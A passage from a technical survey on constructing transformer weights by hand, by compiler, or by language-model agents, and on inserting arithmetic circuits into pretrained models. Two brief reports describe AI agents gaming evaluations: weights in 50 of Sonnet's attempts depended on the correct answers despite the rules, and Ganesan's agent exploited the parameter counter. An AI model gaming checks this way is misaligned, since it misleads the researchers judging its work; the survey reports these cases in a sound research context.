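4. It assigns the blocks to layers, using the longest path from the input to each operation and some rules for merging blocks that can run in parallel. The head needs `is_x`, so it has to come after the feed-forward block.
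5. It gives every variable its own subspace and stacks the blocks.
6. It factors each head's two products into $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, adjusts their shapes and loads them into an ordinary transformer implementation.

Until the last step, step 6, the model is expressed in an intermediate language called Craft, which labels every direction. For example, a matrix in Craft maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. Step 6 turns the labels into numbered rows and columns, so a developer targeting a different transformer implementation has to rewrite only that step.

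The compiler supports only part of RASP. Step 2 requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. The programmer must declare each variable categorical (one-hot) or numerical (a single dimension), and selectors can compare only categorical variables. Feed-forward blocks handle categorical variables exactly, as lookup tables, but approximate numerical functions with straight lines. Programs can't combine selectors with AND, OR or NOT, partly because a single head often cannot compute OR. Every input must begin with BOS, and the model has no layer normalisation. *Tracr* still compiles programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described, although a few of the programs had to be changed.

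The layout is correct but not always the smallest possible. If the compiler received heads M and C as one program, it would reserve a dimension for `is_x` and put head C in the second attention layer, while the hand-built version needs neither the extra dimension nor a second layer.

With a compiler, the designer no longer has to check the heads one by one. If the RASP program is right and the compiler has no bugs, the weights are right up to numerical error. The SHA-256 attempt shows that numerical error matters, because the compiled models failed on long inputs even though the program was the same.

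### Loops and shared layers

A RASP program has a fixed number of steps, and each step that depends on the previous one can require another layer. *ALTA* allows loops and compiles programs to a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, so running a loop more times doesn't require more weights.

Take the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position stores its bit, a running answer and a flag that indicates whether the answer is ready. On every pass, a head reads the answer and the flag from the left neighbour. Once the neighbour's flag is set, the feed-forward part combines its answer with the local bit and sets the local flag. A string of 100 bits takes about 100 passes through one layer. Written without a loop, the same algorithm would take about 100 layers. (A different algorithm, which counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd,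 needs only a few.)

Sharing a layer can also cause interference, because every head runs on every pass, even when its result isn't needed, and always writes to the same dimensions. The feed-forward part therefore has to clear what the heads wrote on the previous pass, and it needs something like the flag to indicate when to use a result.

### A fixed transformer that runs any program

A compiler of this kind produces new weights for every program. The alternative is to write the weights once, so that the transformer acts as a processor, and to supply the program as part of the input. Giannou and colleagues do this for a computer with only one type of instruction, which is enough to express any program. Each instruction contains three addresses $a$, $b$ and $c$. The processor subtracts the number at $a$ from the number at $b$ and stores the result at $b$. If the result is zero or less, it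 continues with the instruction at $c$, and otherwise with the next one.

The input has separate positions for the memory, the program and a scratchpad, which holds the program counter. Nearly everything the heads do is an index lookup:

1. A head at the scratchpad reads the instruction whose address matches the program counter.
2. Two heads use the addresses in that instruction to read the numbers at $a$ and $b$.
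3. Feed-forward layers subtract one number from the other and choose the next value of the counter.
4. At each memory position, a head compares the position's own address with $b$. If they match, the position replaces its number with the result, and otherwise it keeps the old one.

If the numbers at $a$ and $b$ are 5 and 7, the first subtraction leaves 2 at $b$, and the processor moves on to the next instruction. If the program returns to the same instruction, the subtraction gives −3 and the processor jumps to $c$.

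Addresses are binary numbers with digits of +1 and −1, so a processor with 1,024 positions needs only ten dimensions per address. The dot product of two matching addresses equals the number of digits. Each digit that differs lowers it by 2, which makes the score gap between a matching address and any other at least 2. The two heads in step 2 run in parallel, so they must write to different parts of the scratchpad.

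Leakage is more serious here than in a model that runs once, because the output of each pass is the input of the next. If a memory position kept 99.99% of its number on every pass, only 37% would remain after 10,000 passes. The construction therefore rounds the stored digits back to ±1 in every cycle. Giannou and colleagues prove that 13 layers in a loop are enough for a small calculator, basic linear algebra and learning algorithms that use backpropagation.

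*Loom* and Percepta's interpreter implement the idea in running software. *Loom* has 8 layers and overwrites a fixed-size memory on every pass. Percepta's transformer interprets WebAssembly, a compact format to which C programs can be compiled, and the company demonstrated it on a Sudoku solver. The transformer appends each step to its context as tokens rather than overwriting a memory, and its heads look up earlier steps by address. These heads need only two dimensions because the addresses use the code with $j$ and $j^2$. The fast geometric search matters so much because the context grows with every step.

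A processor needs careful checking only once, and after that any program for it is ordinary data. However, all of its heads fetch and store, whether the program sorts numbers or solves a Sudoku. Little can be learned from them about a particular task, so a processor is a poor test case for methods meant to identify what a network computes.

### Constrained training

The models of Friedman and colleagues learn their programs through training, which gradually narrows the variables each head could read to one each for its query, key and value. The trained network is then converted to a Python program. The conversion guarantees that the two agree, but not that either solves the task, and training finds good programs less reliably as the inputs get longer. Training is the natural choice when there is data for a task but no known algorithm.

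### Language models as authors

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write and read weights without a compiler or gradient training. The MIT group calls this weight-space programming. Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps. It also used a network's raw weights to identify which game the network played, and it repaired a fault in a pretrained language model.

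The game networks are ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and no attention heads, so they don't directly test whether a language model can keep heads apart, but they do show how such a model approaches writing weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute in a three-day sprint. Three new networks for the game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original post. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling weights from its training data. Results on the other games were less consistent, with one score above the original and another about half of it.

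Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra designs a program and then compiles it into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its original Breakout network are nonzero, and many of those are so large that the units act as on/off switches. Two language models translated the network back into Python from its weights, without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Earlier models could write a good strategy as Python but not as weights. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 580 with its Breakout program and about 31 with its network.

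When there is no program to compile, the results are much weaker. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing an image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 97%.

Critics also questioned how much the original evidence supports. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the MIT group with releasing complete logs, but points out that some of its eight experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems that the group designed. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a smart human researcher could do all the tasks. Goworek and colleagues add that the reinforcement-learning networks in the comparison were probably badly tuned. The replication is also limited, since most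 of its results come from one to five runs. But the central result, that a language model can write a small working network in a single reply, has held up well.

### Transformers written by an agent

The best evidence on attention heads comes from Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They gave an AI agent a Python file containing a small transformer (three layers, width 64) and an empty function for setting its weights. The agent could change the architecture and build in constants and lookup tables, but it could not train anything or compute answers outside the network. After each attempt, the agent saw the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples and revised the code, for 30 to 50 rounds. Most of the final tests used 2,000 new examples.

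There were 13 algorithmic tasks, including five-digit multiplication, sorting, greatest common divisors and edit distance, and four language tasks. Three Claude models each attempted every task twice. All 26 of Claude Opus 5.5's algorithmic runs reached 100% on the new examples. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each did so in 25 of 26 runs.

The language models differed far more in the size of the models they wrote. The smallest accurate model had a median size of 166 parameters for Opus, 41,600 for Sonnet and 100,000 for Haiku. Opus typically found an accurate model within the first tenth of a run's rounds and spent the rest shrinking it. In the median Opus run, the smallest accurate model was 29 times smaller than the first accurate one.

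A perfect score on 2,000 examples is strong evidence that a model is correct, but not proof. A model that fails on one input in a thousand would still pass such a test about 14% of the time. Compiled models avoid this uncertainty if the source program is correct. Mehta and colleagues also had to check for rule-breaking, because the software could not stop the agent's code from training a model. They reran the weight-writing code on altered data to see whether the weights changed. In 50 of Sonnet's 1,341 attempts, the weights depended on the correct answers, and the team excluded the affected run from its results.

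### What the agent's heads do

Several of the agent's designs use the constructions from earlier sections. The model that reverses the order of three words turns "cat_dog_pig=" into "pig_dog_cat" with a single head and no feed-forward layer. Each position's key is its number, counted from 1, and the query at output step $i$, counted from 0, is

$$9 + i - 8\left\lfloor \tfrac{i}{4} \right\rfloor$$

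The score is the negative squared distance between the two, as in the index lookup with $j$ and $j^2$. The head therefore copies positions 9 to 12, then 5 to 8, then 1 to 3. Position 12 holds the equals sign, which the model treats as an underscore. The head uses hard attention instead of softmax, so unselected positions get no weight, but an ordinary transformer could not run it unchanged.

A model that evaluates chains of logical operations has a head that reads the previous position. The position codes are points on a circle, 30° apart, and the head forms its query by rotating the current position's code back one step and multiplying it by 200. The target's neighbours score $200(1-\cos 30°) \approx 27$ less than the target, so each gets about $e^{-27}$ times its weight. The model applies a single layer, containing this head and two feed-forward neurons, ten times, much like the loops in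 *ALTA*.

The model for greatest common divisors uses six heads to read two three-digit numbers. Each head fetches one digit and multiplies it by 100, 10 or 1. Three heads write to one dimension and three to another, and the outputs in each dimension add up to one of the numbers. For 084 and 036, the heads contribute 0, 80 and 4 to the first number and 0, 30 and 6 to the second. Having heads share a dimension would usually be a fault, but here the specified result is the sum of their outputs.

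Feed-forward layers do the rest. An earlier version of the model repeats one block of three neurons 1,000 times. On each pass it replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$, which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged:

$$(84,36) \to (48,36) \to (12,36) \to (24,12) \to (12,12) \to (0,12) \to (12,0)$$

After that the pair stays the same, and its nonzero number is the answer.

The multiplication model makes attention itself multiply. At a digit $b$ of the second number, a head gives position $i$ of the first number, counted from 0, a score of $\ln(b \cdot 10^{4-i})$. After the exponential, the unnormalised weight is $b \cdot 10^{4-i}$. The head also attends to a sink at the multiplication sign, whose value is zero and whose unnormalised weight $S$ is about $10^{17}$. If $a_i$ are the digits of the first number $A$, the head returns

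$$\frac{\sum_i b \cdot 10^{4-i}\, a_i}{S + \sum_i b \cdot 10^{4-i}} \approx \frac{bA}{S}$$

Multiplying by $S$ gives $bA$. The sink takes nearly all the attention, so the denominator barely changes with the digits and the softmax behaves like a plain exponential. For $b = 3$, the weights on the digits add up to 33,333, which makes the result too small by about three parts in $10^{13}$. In the next layer, one head adds these products with the right place values, and another reads the part of the answer the model has already written. The difference between the sum and that partial answer determines the next digit. The design works only in 64-bit arithmetic, and one wrong digit would spoil all the later ones.

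### Rules for language

The language tasks have no known algorithm, and the agent wrote crude rules for them. Its models did better than always giving the most common answer on three of the four tasks, but not on the fourth, which was deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. The models also stayed large, at about 190,000 parameters.

The best sentiment classifier starts with heads that form a shift register. Each head copies the character from a fixed number of places back, so that one position holds a stretch of recent text. The heads must write to separate dimensions, because adding the letters together would lose their order. A feed-forward layer then recognises 1,515 hand-written word patterns in this text, using one neuron for each. Attention in the next layer detects an earlier negating word and flips the positive evidence that follows it. A last layer adds up the evidence.

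The agent's model for sorting questions into six types uses the same idea and shows the numbers. Twenty heads copy a five-bit letter code from different distances, which fills 100 dimensions if each copy gets its own. About 400 neurons detect keywords. At the equals sign, a head then selects the most important keyword, with the score

$$300 \times \text{priority} - 3 \times \text{position}$$

The position term makes the earliest keyword win a tie. Questions have at most 80 characters, so the term varies by less than 240 and cannot outweigh a difference in priority, provided the priorities are whole numbers. This is the rule for tie-breaking bonuses from the discussion of sharp attention. Opus's models for this task averaged 87.3% accuracy. Most errors came from missing keywords or from the wrong keyword winning, which are problems with the rules rather than interference between heads.

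### Rebuilding a model from its description

To test whether the models were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Opus describe each one in at most 200 words. A new session then rebuilt the model from the description alone. The rebuilt algorithmic models all scored 100%, and the rebuilt language models lost 1.4 percentage points on average.

The perfect scores mean little by themselves, because sessions that received no description also scored 100% on the algorithmic tasks. The size of the rebuilt models is better evidence. With a description they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, and without one 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models also matched the originals' behaviour more closely, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51. The descriptions therefore do convey how the models work, although they come from the same language model that wrote them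 and read them, and a person might find them harder to use. (The multiplication model takes some effort.)

Mehta and colleagues found no new computational principles in the results. The agent translated textbook algorithms into weights and combined known components in a few layers. That makes it a flexible compiler for tasks that someone already knows how to solve. Unlike *Tracr*, it can choose a different encoding for each task and look for ways to save parameters.

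### The addition contest

The algorithmic tasks were inspired by AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's contest to find the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right and write each answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code may not do any of the arithmetic. The contest began with two coding agents that trained models of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10.

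Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* in October a 5-parameter model that adds ten-digit numbers. An AI agent wrote it in eight minutes for about a dollar, and it got all 10,010 test sums right. Ganesan gives the earlier record as 10 parameters under a strict count, or a disputed 6. The model has one attention layer with two heads, and their position code repeats every 11 positions. With ten-digit numbers and a single separator, digits of equal place value are 11 positions apart and have the same code, so a head can attend equally to both and return half their sum. The model has no separate variable for the carry and computes it from the digits it has already written.

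Such records depend heavily on how one counts parameters. AdderBoard counts a number once even if it appears in many places in the weights, and it doesn't count fixed sine-cosine position codes. *TinyAdder*, a model with 9 parameters, includes a note from its author admitting that it stretches the rules. In the session after the 5-parameter model, Ganesan's agent exploited the parameter counter instead of improving the design. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with stricter rules, which also count frozen parameters and most stored constants.

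The parameter count is also a poor guide for someone who wants separate heads. Reusing one number in several matrices lowers the count, but the designer then can't adjust that number for one head without changing the others that use it. For example, if head M needs a larger sharpening factor than head C, the two heads can't share one number for it.

### When a transformer is the wrong target

A language model that can choose any architecture may not choose a transformer. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to write networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. When free to choose the architecture, all three models wrote short facts as sentences and turned each into a row of a sparse table. A fixed procedure then compares the question and each possible answer with the rows.

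Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a first such table that reached 50.8% accuracy and a later version that reached 54.4%. The weights it wrote for a two-layer transformer reached 36.1%, where guessing gives 25%. After further training on such questions, the small pretrained models in the comparison scored between 39.2% and 82.1%, so the weakest did worse than either table.

Ok and Lee link the difference to interference. They describe both designs as memories that return

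$$f(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \sigma(k_i^{\top} x)$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of fact $i$ and $\sigma$ determines how strongly each match counts. In the written transformer, the keys are dense and overlap, so a question that matches one fact also retrieves parts of others. In the table, a key has about seven nonzero entries out of 3,368, and the procedure keeps only the best rows. Deleting a fact from the table changed about one answer out of 3,530. When Opus put the same facts into a transformer, it did worse than a plain keyword search over the sentences. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the table also has hand-written rules for such things as negation.

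The result concerns large collections of facts and suggests that a language model has trouble keeping thousands of items separate in a shared space. It is not evidence against constructed heads for algorithms, where a few variables can each have their own dimensions.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing and writing weights. The best agents could write working control networks without running them, but they could not reliably tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. An agent asked to put an OR selector into one head may therefore keep adjusting the weights until they pass a few tests. A designer should settle by proof whether a construction is possible before giving it to an agent.

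### Choosing a method

For two heads like M and C, writing the matrices by hand is quickest and gives the smallest model. A compiler is better once the task has more than a few dependent steps and correctness matters more than size. An agent is most useful when the model has to be small or needs an architecture that no compiler supports, but somebody has to check its work.

| Method | Guarantee | Size | Effort | Readability |
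|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing matrices by hand | As good as the designer's proof | Can be very small | Grows quickly with the number of heads | High, if the designer documents each subspace |
| *Tracr* | Follows the program, up to numerical error | Wide, with a subspace for every variable | A short program without loops | High, with a label for every direction |
| *ALTA* | Follows the program, up to numerical error | One shared layer that runs many times | A program with loops | High, with a list of rules |
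| Fixed processor, such as *Loom* | Covers every program once the processor is correct | Fixed weights, but many passes | High once, then ordinary programming | The program is readable, but the heads only fetch and store |
| Constrained training | The Python version matches the network, which may still fail at the task | Grows with every head | Data and a training run | Good for small models |
| Language-model agent | None beyond the tests it passes | Median of 166 parameters for Opus on algorithmic tasks | 30 to 50 automatic rounds, plus an audit | Often good, but depends on an accurate description |

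## Adding constructed heads to a pretrained model

Heads M and C get empty dimensions because the designer sets the width of their model. A pretrained model has no empty dimensions, so whatever a new head writes is added to dimensions the host model already reads. The new heads also have to work with the host's position encoding, normalisation and tokeniser.

### Clearing dimensions

One way to make room is to delete part of the host's signal. Let $h$ be the stream vector at a position, $d$ its width and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$ the matrix of average products of its entries. The eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_d$ of $\Sigma$ give the average squared signal along $d$ perpendicular directions. To clear $K$ dimensions, the designer chooses $K$ perpendicular directions of length 1, makes them the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtracts $UU^{\top}h$ from the stream. Sah gives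 a lower bound on the average squared loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert UU^{\top}h\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(U^{\top}\Sigma U) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=d-K+1}^{d} \sigma_i$$

The trace is the total signal along the chosen directions, and it is smallest when those are the $K$ directions the host uses least. If a four-dimensional stream had eigenvalues of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5, clearing two dimensions would discard at least 1.5 out of 15.5, or about 10% of the signal. Clearing $K$ dimensions discards no signal only if $K$ of the eigenvalues are zero, and in a pretrained model none of them is.

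The bound measures only the size of the lost signal, but later layers may depend heavily on a direction that carries little signal. Sah measured the damage with KL divergence, which compares two models' next-token probabilities and is 0 when they agree. In a host with 2,560 dimensions, clearing 48 of them caused at least 43 times as much divergence as appending 1,140 new ones. Clearing enough for a whole arithmetic circuit raised the host's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 14.3 to 1,743. The circuit still got 97.5% of its sums right, so a test of the new heads alone would not have revealed the damage to the host. Tracr-Injection, an earlier method that Sah cites, also clears a subspace but then trains the model to recover, and clearing isn't usable without such training.

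### Appending dimensions

The alternative is to make the stream wider. The host keeps its $d$ dimensions, the circuit gets $K$ new ones, and zeros in the weights keep the two blocks apart, as in parallel composition. Normalisation still connects them, because even $K$ empty dimensions lower the average square that RMSNorm uses and make the host read all its own values too large. Multiplying the host's normalisation weights by

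$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+K}}$$

corrects this. For IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, with 1,140 new dimensions, the factor is 0.83. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, with 2,555, it is 0.71. The 14 dimensions of the running example would need a factor of only 0.997.

After the correction, only the content of the new dimensions affects the host. Sah therefore scales the circuit's token codes down to 1/16 in Granite and 1/512 in Qwen, which keeps the shift in the first layer below 0.03% in both.

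The new dimensions must also be separate coordinates, because RMSNorm has a different weight for each coordinate. When Sah mixed old and new coordinates with a 30° rotation, perplexity rose above 100 million and the circuit got every sum wrong.

Qwen uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so the codes that mark digits for the circuit would otherwise add to the scores of those digits as next tokens. Sah stores each code twice and gives the two copies normalisation weights of +255 and −255, so that they cancel unless the circuit writes an answer. With the codes already scaled down, however, a version without this cancellation matched the full design on arithmetic and perplexity.

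### Heads that read a fixed distance back

Granite's rotary encoding turns pairs of coordinates in each query and key, so a constructed head can read the token a fixed distance $d_0$ back. Apart from an overall scale, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$S(\delta) = \sum_m w_m \cos(\delta\,\omega_m) \qquad \delta = t - s - d_0$$

where $\omega_m$ is the rotation speed of pair $m$. The designer chooses the frequency weights $w_m$ through the sizes of the query and key entries, and makes them add up to 1 so that the target scores $S(0) = 1$.

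With positive weights, wrong positions still score at least 0.61, because many of Granite's pairs turn very slowly. Sah makes some of the weights negative by flipping the sign of the matching key entries and chooses the weights so that every position 1 to 1,024 places from the target scores −0.355 or less.

Each token also has an activity flag, which is 1 if the token is part of the circuit's input and 0 otherwise. The flag multiplies the token's key and value, which leaves three kinds of position:

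| Position | Value | Score with positive weights | Score with signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, if active | Payload | 1 | 1 |
| Any other active position | Payload | At least 0.61 | At most −0.355 |
| Any inactive position | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signs of the weights matter most when the target is inactive and the head should return nothing. With the scores multiplied by 20 and signed weights, an inactive position scores 0 and an active one scores at most −7.1, so the head attends mostly to positions whose value is zero. With positive weights, an active position scores at least 12.2 and gets about 200,000 times the attention weight of an inactive one, so the head returns an unrelated number.

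Sah uses the term "self-sink" for where an inactive head attends, because the head can attend to its own position. By the formula, all inactive positions tie at 0 and share the attention, but the result is the same. The self-sink serves the same purpose as BOS in *Tracr*, without requiring the host model to keep anything particular at its first token.

### Copying a reference value

As described earlier, Sah's heads copy a constant 1 along with each value, so that a later division cancels the source's normalisation factor $\lambda_s$. For a payload $x_s$, the two copies arrive as

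$$\hat r_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\, c_s \lambda_s \qquad \hat v_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\, c_s \lambda_s x_s$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $c_s$ the activity flag, and the result is $\hat v_t/\hat r_t$.

The division also removes most of the effect of leakage. Suppose the payload is 7, the factor is 2, and the target gets 80% of the attention while inactive positions get the rest. The head returns 1.6 instead of 2 and 11.2 instead of 14, but dividing 11.2 by 1.6 still gives exactly 7. Only attention on other active positions causes an error, and those positions have the lowest scores. When Sah's Granite circuit used a reference value from the destination instead of copying one from the source, its accuracy on 150 sums fell from 100% to zero.

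Heads M and C could both be added to such a host. Because of the causal mask, head M has to write its results after the input, as in the padding example, where position $4+i$ reads position $5-i$, at distances of 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the residual stream holds a one-hot label for $i$, $W_Q$ can map each label to the query for the right distance, so one head can handle all four distances.

Head C can use zero queries and keys, so that it attends equally to every token up to and including the current one, even in unrelated text. At the `a` in `BOS x a c x`, with BOS inactive, the average flag is 2/3 and the average of the `x` marks is 1/3. Dividing the second by the first gives the required 1/2, apart from the small error that unequal normalisation factors cause in averages.

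### Hosts with recurrent layers

Qwen 3.5 4B mixes two kinds of layer. Eight of its 32 layers use attention, and the other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer whose heads each keep a matrix $S$ as memory and update it at every token:

$$S_t = g\,S_{t-1} + \beta\, k_t\,(v_t - g\,S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t)^{\top}$$

The gate $g$ determines how much of the old memory is kept, and the write strength $\beta$ determines how far the new value replaces what was stored under the key $k_t$. Before the update, a short convolution gives each token access to the inputs of the three tokens before it.

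Sah's Qwen circuit leaves all eight attention layers unchanged. It sets the gate to a number so small that it rounds to zero, which switches the memory off, and uses the convolution to move values one, two or three places. Chains of such moves reach nine places. The convolution's output passes through the SiLU function, which would distort the values, so the circuit sends $u$ through one channel and $-u$ through another and subtracts:

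$$\mathrm{SiLU}(u) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-u) = u$$

Of the two models, only Granite provides evidence about constructed attention heads, because it carries data between tokens through 25 added key-value heads, while Qwen uses recurrent layers.

### Six-digit arithmetic

The circuits add, subtract and multiply signed whole numbers of up to six digits. In a multiplication, the two factors can have at most seven digits between them. Sah tested both models on 1,200 new problems:

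| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, whole number correct | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| With circuit, tokens written by the circuit correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| With circuit, whole number correct | 97.08% | 99.50% |

Running Granite's circuit in 32-bit arithmetic raises the 99.17% to 100%. The gap between the last two rows arises after the circuit has finished. For "10+ -8=", the Qwen circuit correctly writes 2 and switches off, and the host model then appends a 0. This happens mostly with bare equations. When the equation was in the middle of a sentence, Granite gave the right answer and continued normally in 98% of tests, and Qwen did so in 100%.

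The host model can also disturb the circuit. Without a BOS token, Granite uses the first token as an attention sink and stores a very large vector there. Normalisation then shrinks the circuit's values at that position. On 32 short prompts that began directly with a number, such as "999+1=", accuracy was only 71.9%. Sah traced one failure in detail and found that the circuit did not recognise the equation and stayed off.

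As a baseline, Sah fine-tuned the same two models on 12,800 arithmetic examples with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to the weights. Granite reached 42.2% and Qwen 61.7%, and neither could continue a sentence fluently after the answer. But the unmodified Qwen scored 73.7% on the same kind of problem, so the fine-tuning made it worse. The 400-step run is therefore a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how well fine-tuning could do.

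### Removing one part at a time

Sah removed the parts of the design one by one and measured both arithmetic and performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Change | Granite: arithmetic | Granite: ARC | Qwen: arithmetic | Qwen: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| Extra width but no circuit | 24.7% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 92.7% |
| Feed-forward layers tuned to a single scale | 8.3% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 91.5% |
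| Positive frequency weights | 15.0% | 75.5% | – | – |
| Recurrent memory left on | – | – | 51.1% | 92.0% |
| No correction for the added width | 92.2% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

A constructed circuit and its host model can interfere with each other. Using positive frequency weights makes the circuit fail but barely affects the host's performance. Without the width correction, Granite's circuit still works, but the host's score on science questions drops by 19 points. Testing only the circuit or only the host would miss one of these faults.

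The circuit also needs rules that keep it off when, for example, the equation is part of a longer chain or contains decimals. Without those rules, it switched on for 27% of unsuitable prompts in Granite and 36% in Qwen. With them, it did not switch on in either model for any of 10,400 such prompts.

### Effects on the host

Adding the circuits hardly changed the host models' benchmark scores. On 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, Granite went from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen from 75.6% to 76.4%. Across five benchmarks with 4,392 questions, Granite gained 0.46 percentage points and Qwen gained 0.23.

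The models are not identical to the originals, though. When Sah generated 48 tokens from each of 80 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, 40 of Granite's continuations and 62 of Qwen's exactly matched those of the original models. The circuit itself adds nothing to the output on unrelated text, but the changed normalisation causes small rounding differences. These can change which token is chosen, and that can change the rest of the continuation.

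An earlier version of the Granite circuit did far more damage, lowering the score on 60 GSM8K problems from 68.3% to 36.7%, because it wrote each digit as a separate token, whereas Granite's tokeniser groups up to three digits. In 18 of the 19 newly failed problems, the circuit's arithmetic was right but Granite then used the wrong value, for instance treating 6 and 4 as 6.4. The original Granite made the same kind of mistake when Sah gave it numbers split this way. Writing the digits in the usual groups raised the score to 70%. A constructed head must therefore produce output in the form the host model normally uses, even when its dimensions are completely separate.

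The extra width also takes a lot of memory if the software stores all the zeros. Granite grows from 3.7 to 7.2 billion parameters, of which the circuit uses 1.3 million. Sah instead stores the circuit separately and lets it share only the normalisation factor with the host. Memory use then rises from 6.8 GiB to 7.9 GiB instead of 13.6 GiB, and processing a 2,048-token prompt takes 36% longer than in the original model.

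Reusing dimensions would reduce the width but add nonzero weights, because erasing old values takes extra neurons. In an automatically compiled version for Granite, reuse cut the new dimensions from 1,735 to 1,302 and raised the number of nonzero weights from 1.07 to 1.40 million. If the software skips the zeros, writing each variable only once takes less computation.

### Where Gemma 4 failed

Sah also tried a smaller circuit, which evaluates true-or-false formulas, in Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The last 18 of the model's 42 layers share keys and values with other layers instead of computing their own. Heads constructed in those layers overwrote the shared keys and values, and the circuit evaluated 47.9% of formulas correctly and switched on for 30 of 60 unsuitable prompts. Gemma also normalises each layer's output and rescales the residual stream after every layer. Ignoring either step gave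 an accuracy of 10.9%.

The circuit got all 64 test formulas right when both steps were taken into account and all heads were in the first 19 layers. It is still unknown whether the full arithmetic circuit can work in Gemma. A designer has to check which layers of the host model have independent keys and values before assigning heads.

### A processor with recurrent memory

Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, put a 32-bit RISC-V processor into Qwen 3.5 4B as 11 layers in front of the original 32. Attention heads do the lookups, feed-forward layers do the arithmetic, and the recurrent layers serve as memory. The memory uses the opposite setting from Sah's circuit. With $g = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and a one-hot key $e_j$, the update becomes

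$$S_t = S_{t-1} + e_j\,(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top}e_j)^{\top}$$

which replaces row $j$ with $v_t$ and leaves every other row as it was. A one-hot query reads the row back exactly. Unlike attention's store of past keys and values, this memory stays the same size however long the text gets.

The processor passes the official RISC-V tests and has run 18 million instructions without an error. Qwen sends work to the processor in its existing tool-calling format, and the added layers write the reply. On large multiplications, the combined model scored 97.5%, against 55% for plain Qwen and 100% for Qwen with a Python tool. On large divisions, the scores were 97.5%, 72.5% and 95%, in the same order. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), each set has only 40 questions, so the processor and the Python tool differ by one question on each.

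*Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026) reports a KL divergence of 0.0006 for the host model on ordinary text, against a noise floor of 0.0005, and no mismatches with a reference machine at about 230,000 output positions. These figures may come from an earlier version with a simpler processor. The separation between the processor and Qwen also depends on a small driver program outside the weights, which keeps the processor's working tokens away from Qwen's own layers.

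### One network inside another

A processor is slow at running a neural network. In QwenPU, an extension of the same project, a tiny story-writing model runs as a program and takes about 25,000 host tokens per character. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled a story writer directly into Qwen3.5-0.8B, so each character takes one host token.

To make this possible, they trained the story writer under restrictions. Its weights are whole numbers, and each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its input sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units compute this exactly:

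$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta)$$

The host runs in bfloat16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so the training also limits the range of each sum. These restrictions reduce quality. The story writer uses 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs.

The 40 added layers output exactly zero on ordinary text, and a flag mutes Qwen's layers on story characters. The muting is incomplete because Qwen's attention layers still store keys for the story characters and its convolutions still take them as input, so traces of a story can carry over into later text.

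Chawla and Dhiman compared the combined model with the original on 16 prompts. The KL divergence averaged 0.00067, and 15 of the 16 continuations were identical for 32 tokens. With the 4B host, the divergence was 0.00069, but only 11 continuations were identical. The story writer also produced the same 300 characters as its reference version, both alone and after a conversation. The smaller host also controlled when the story writer was used, and wrongly used it for 4 of 30 other requests, including one for a haiku and a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower.

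The combined 0.8B model takes up 18.1 GB, mostly because its residual stream grew from 1,024 to 5,632 dimensions. Chawla and Dhiman do not claim that the combined model is better than running the story writer as a separate program.

### Switched modules

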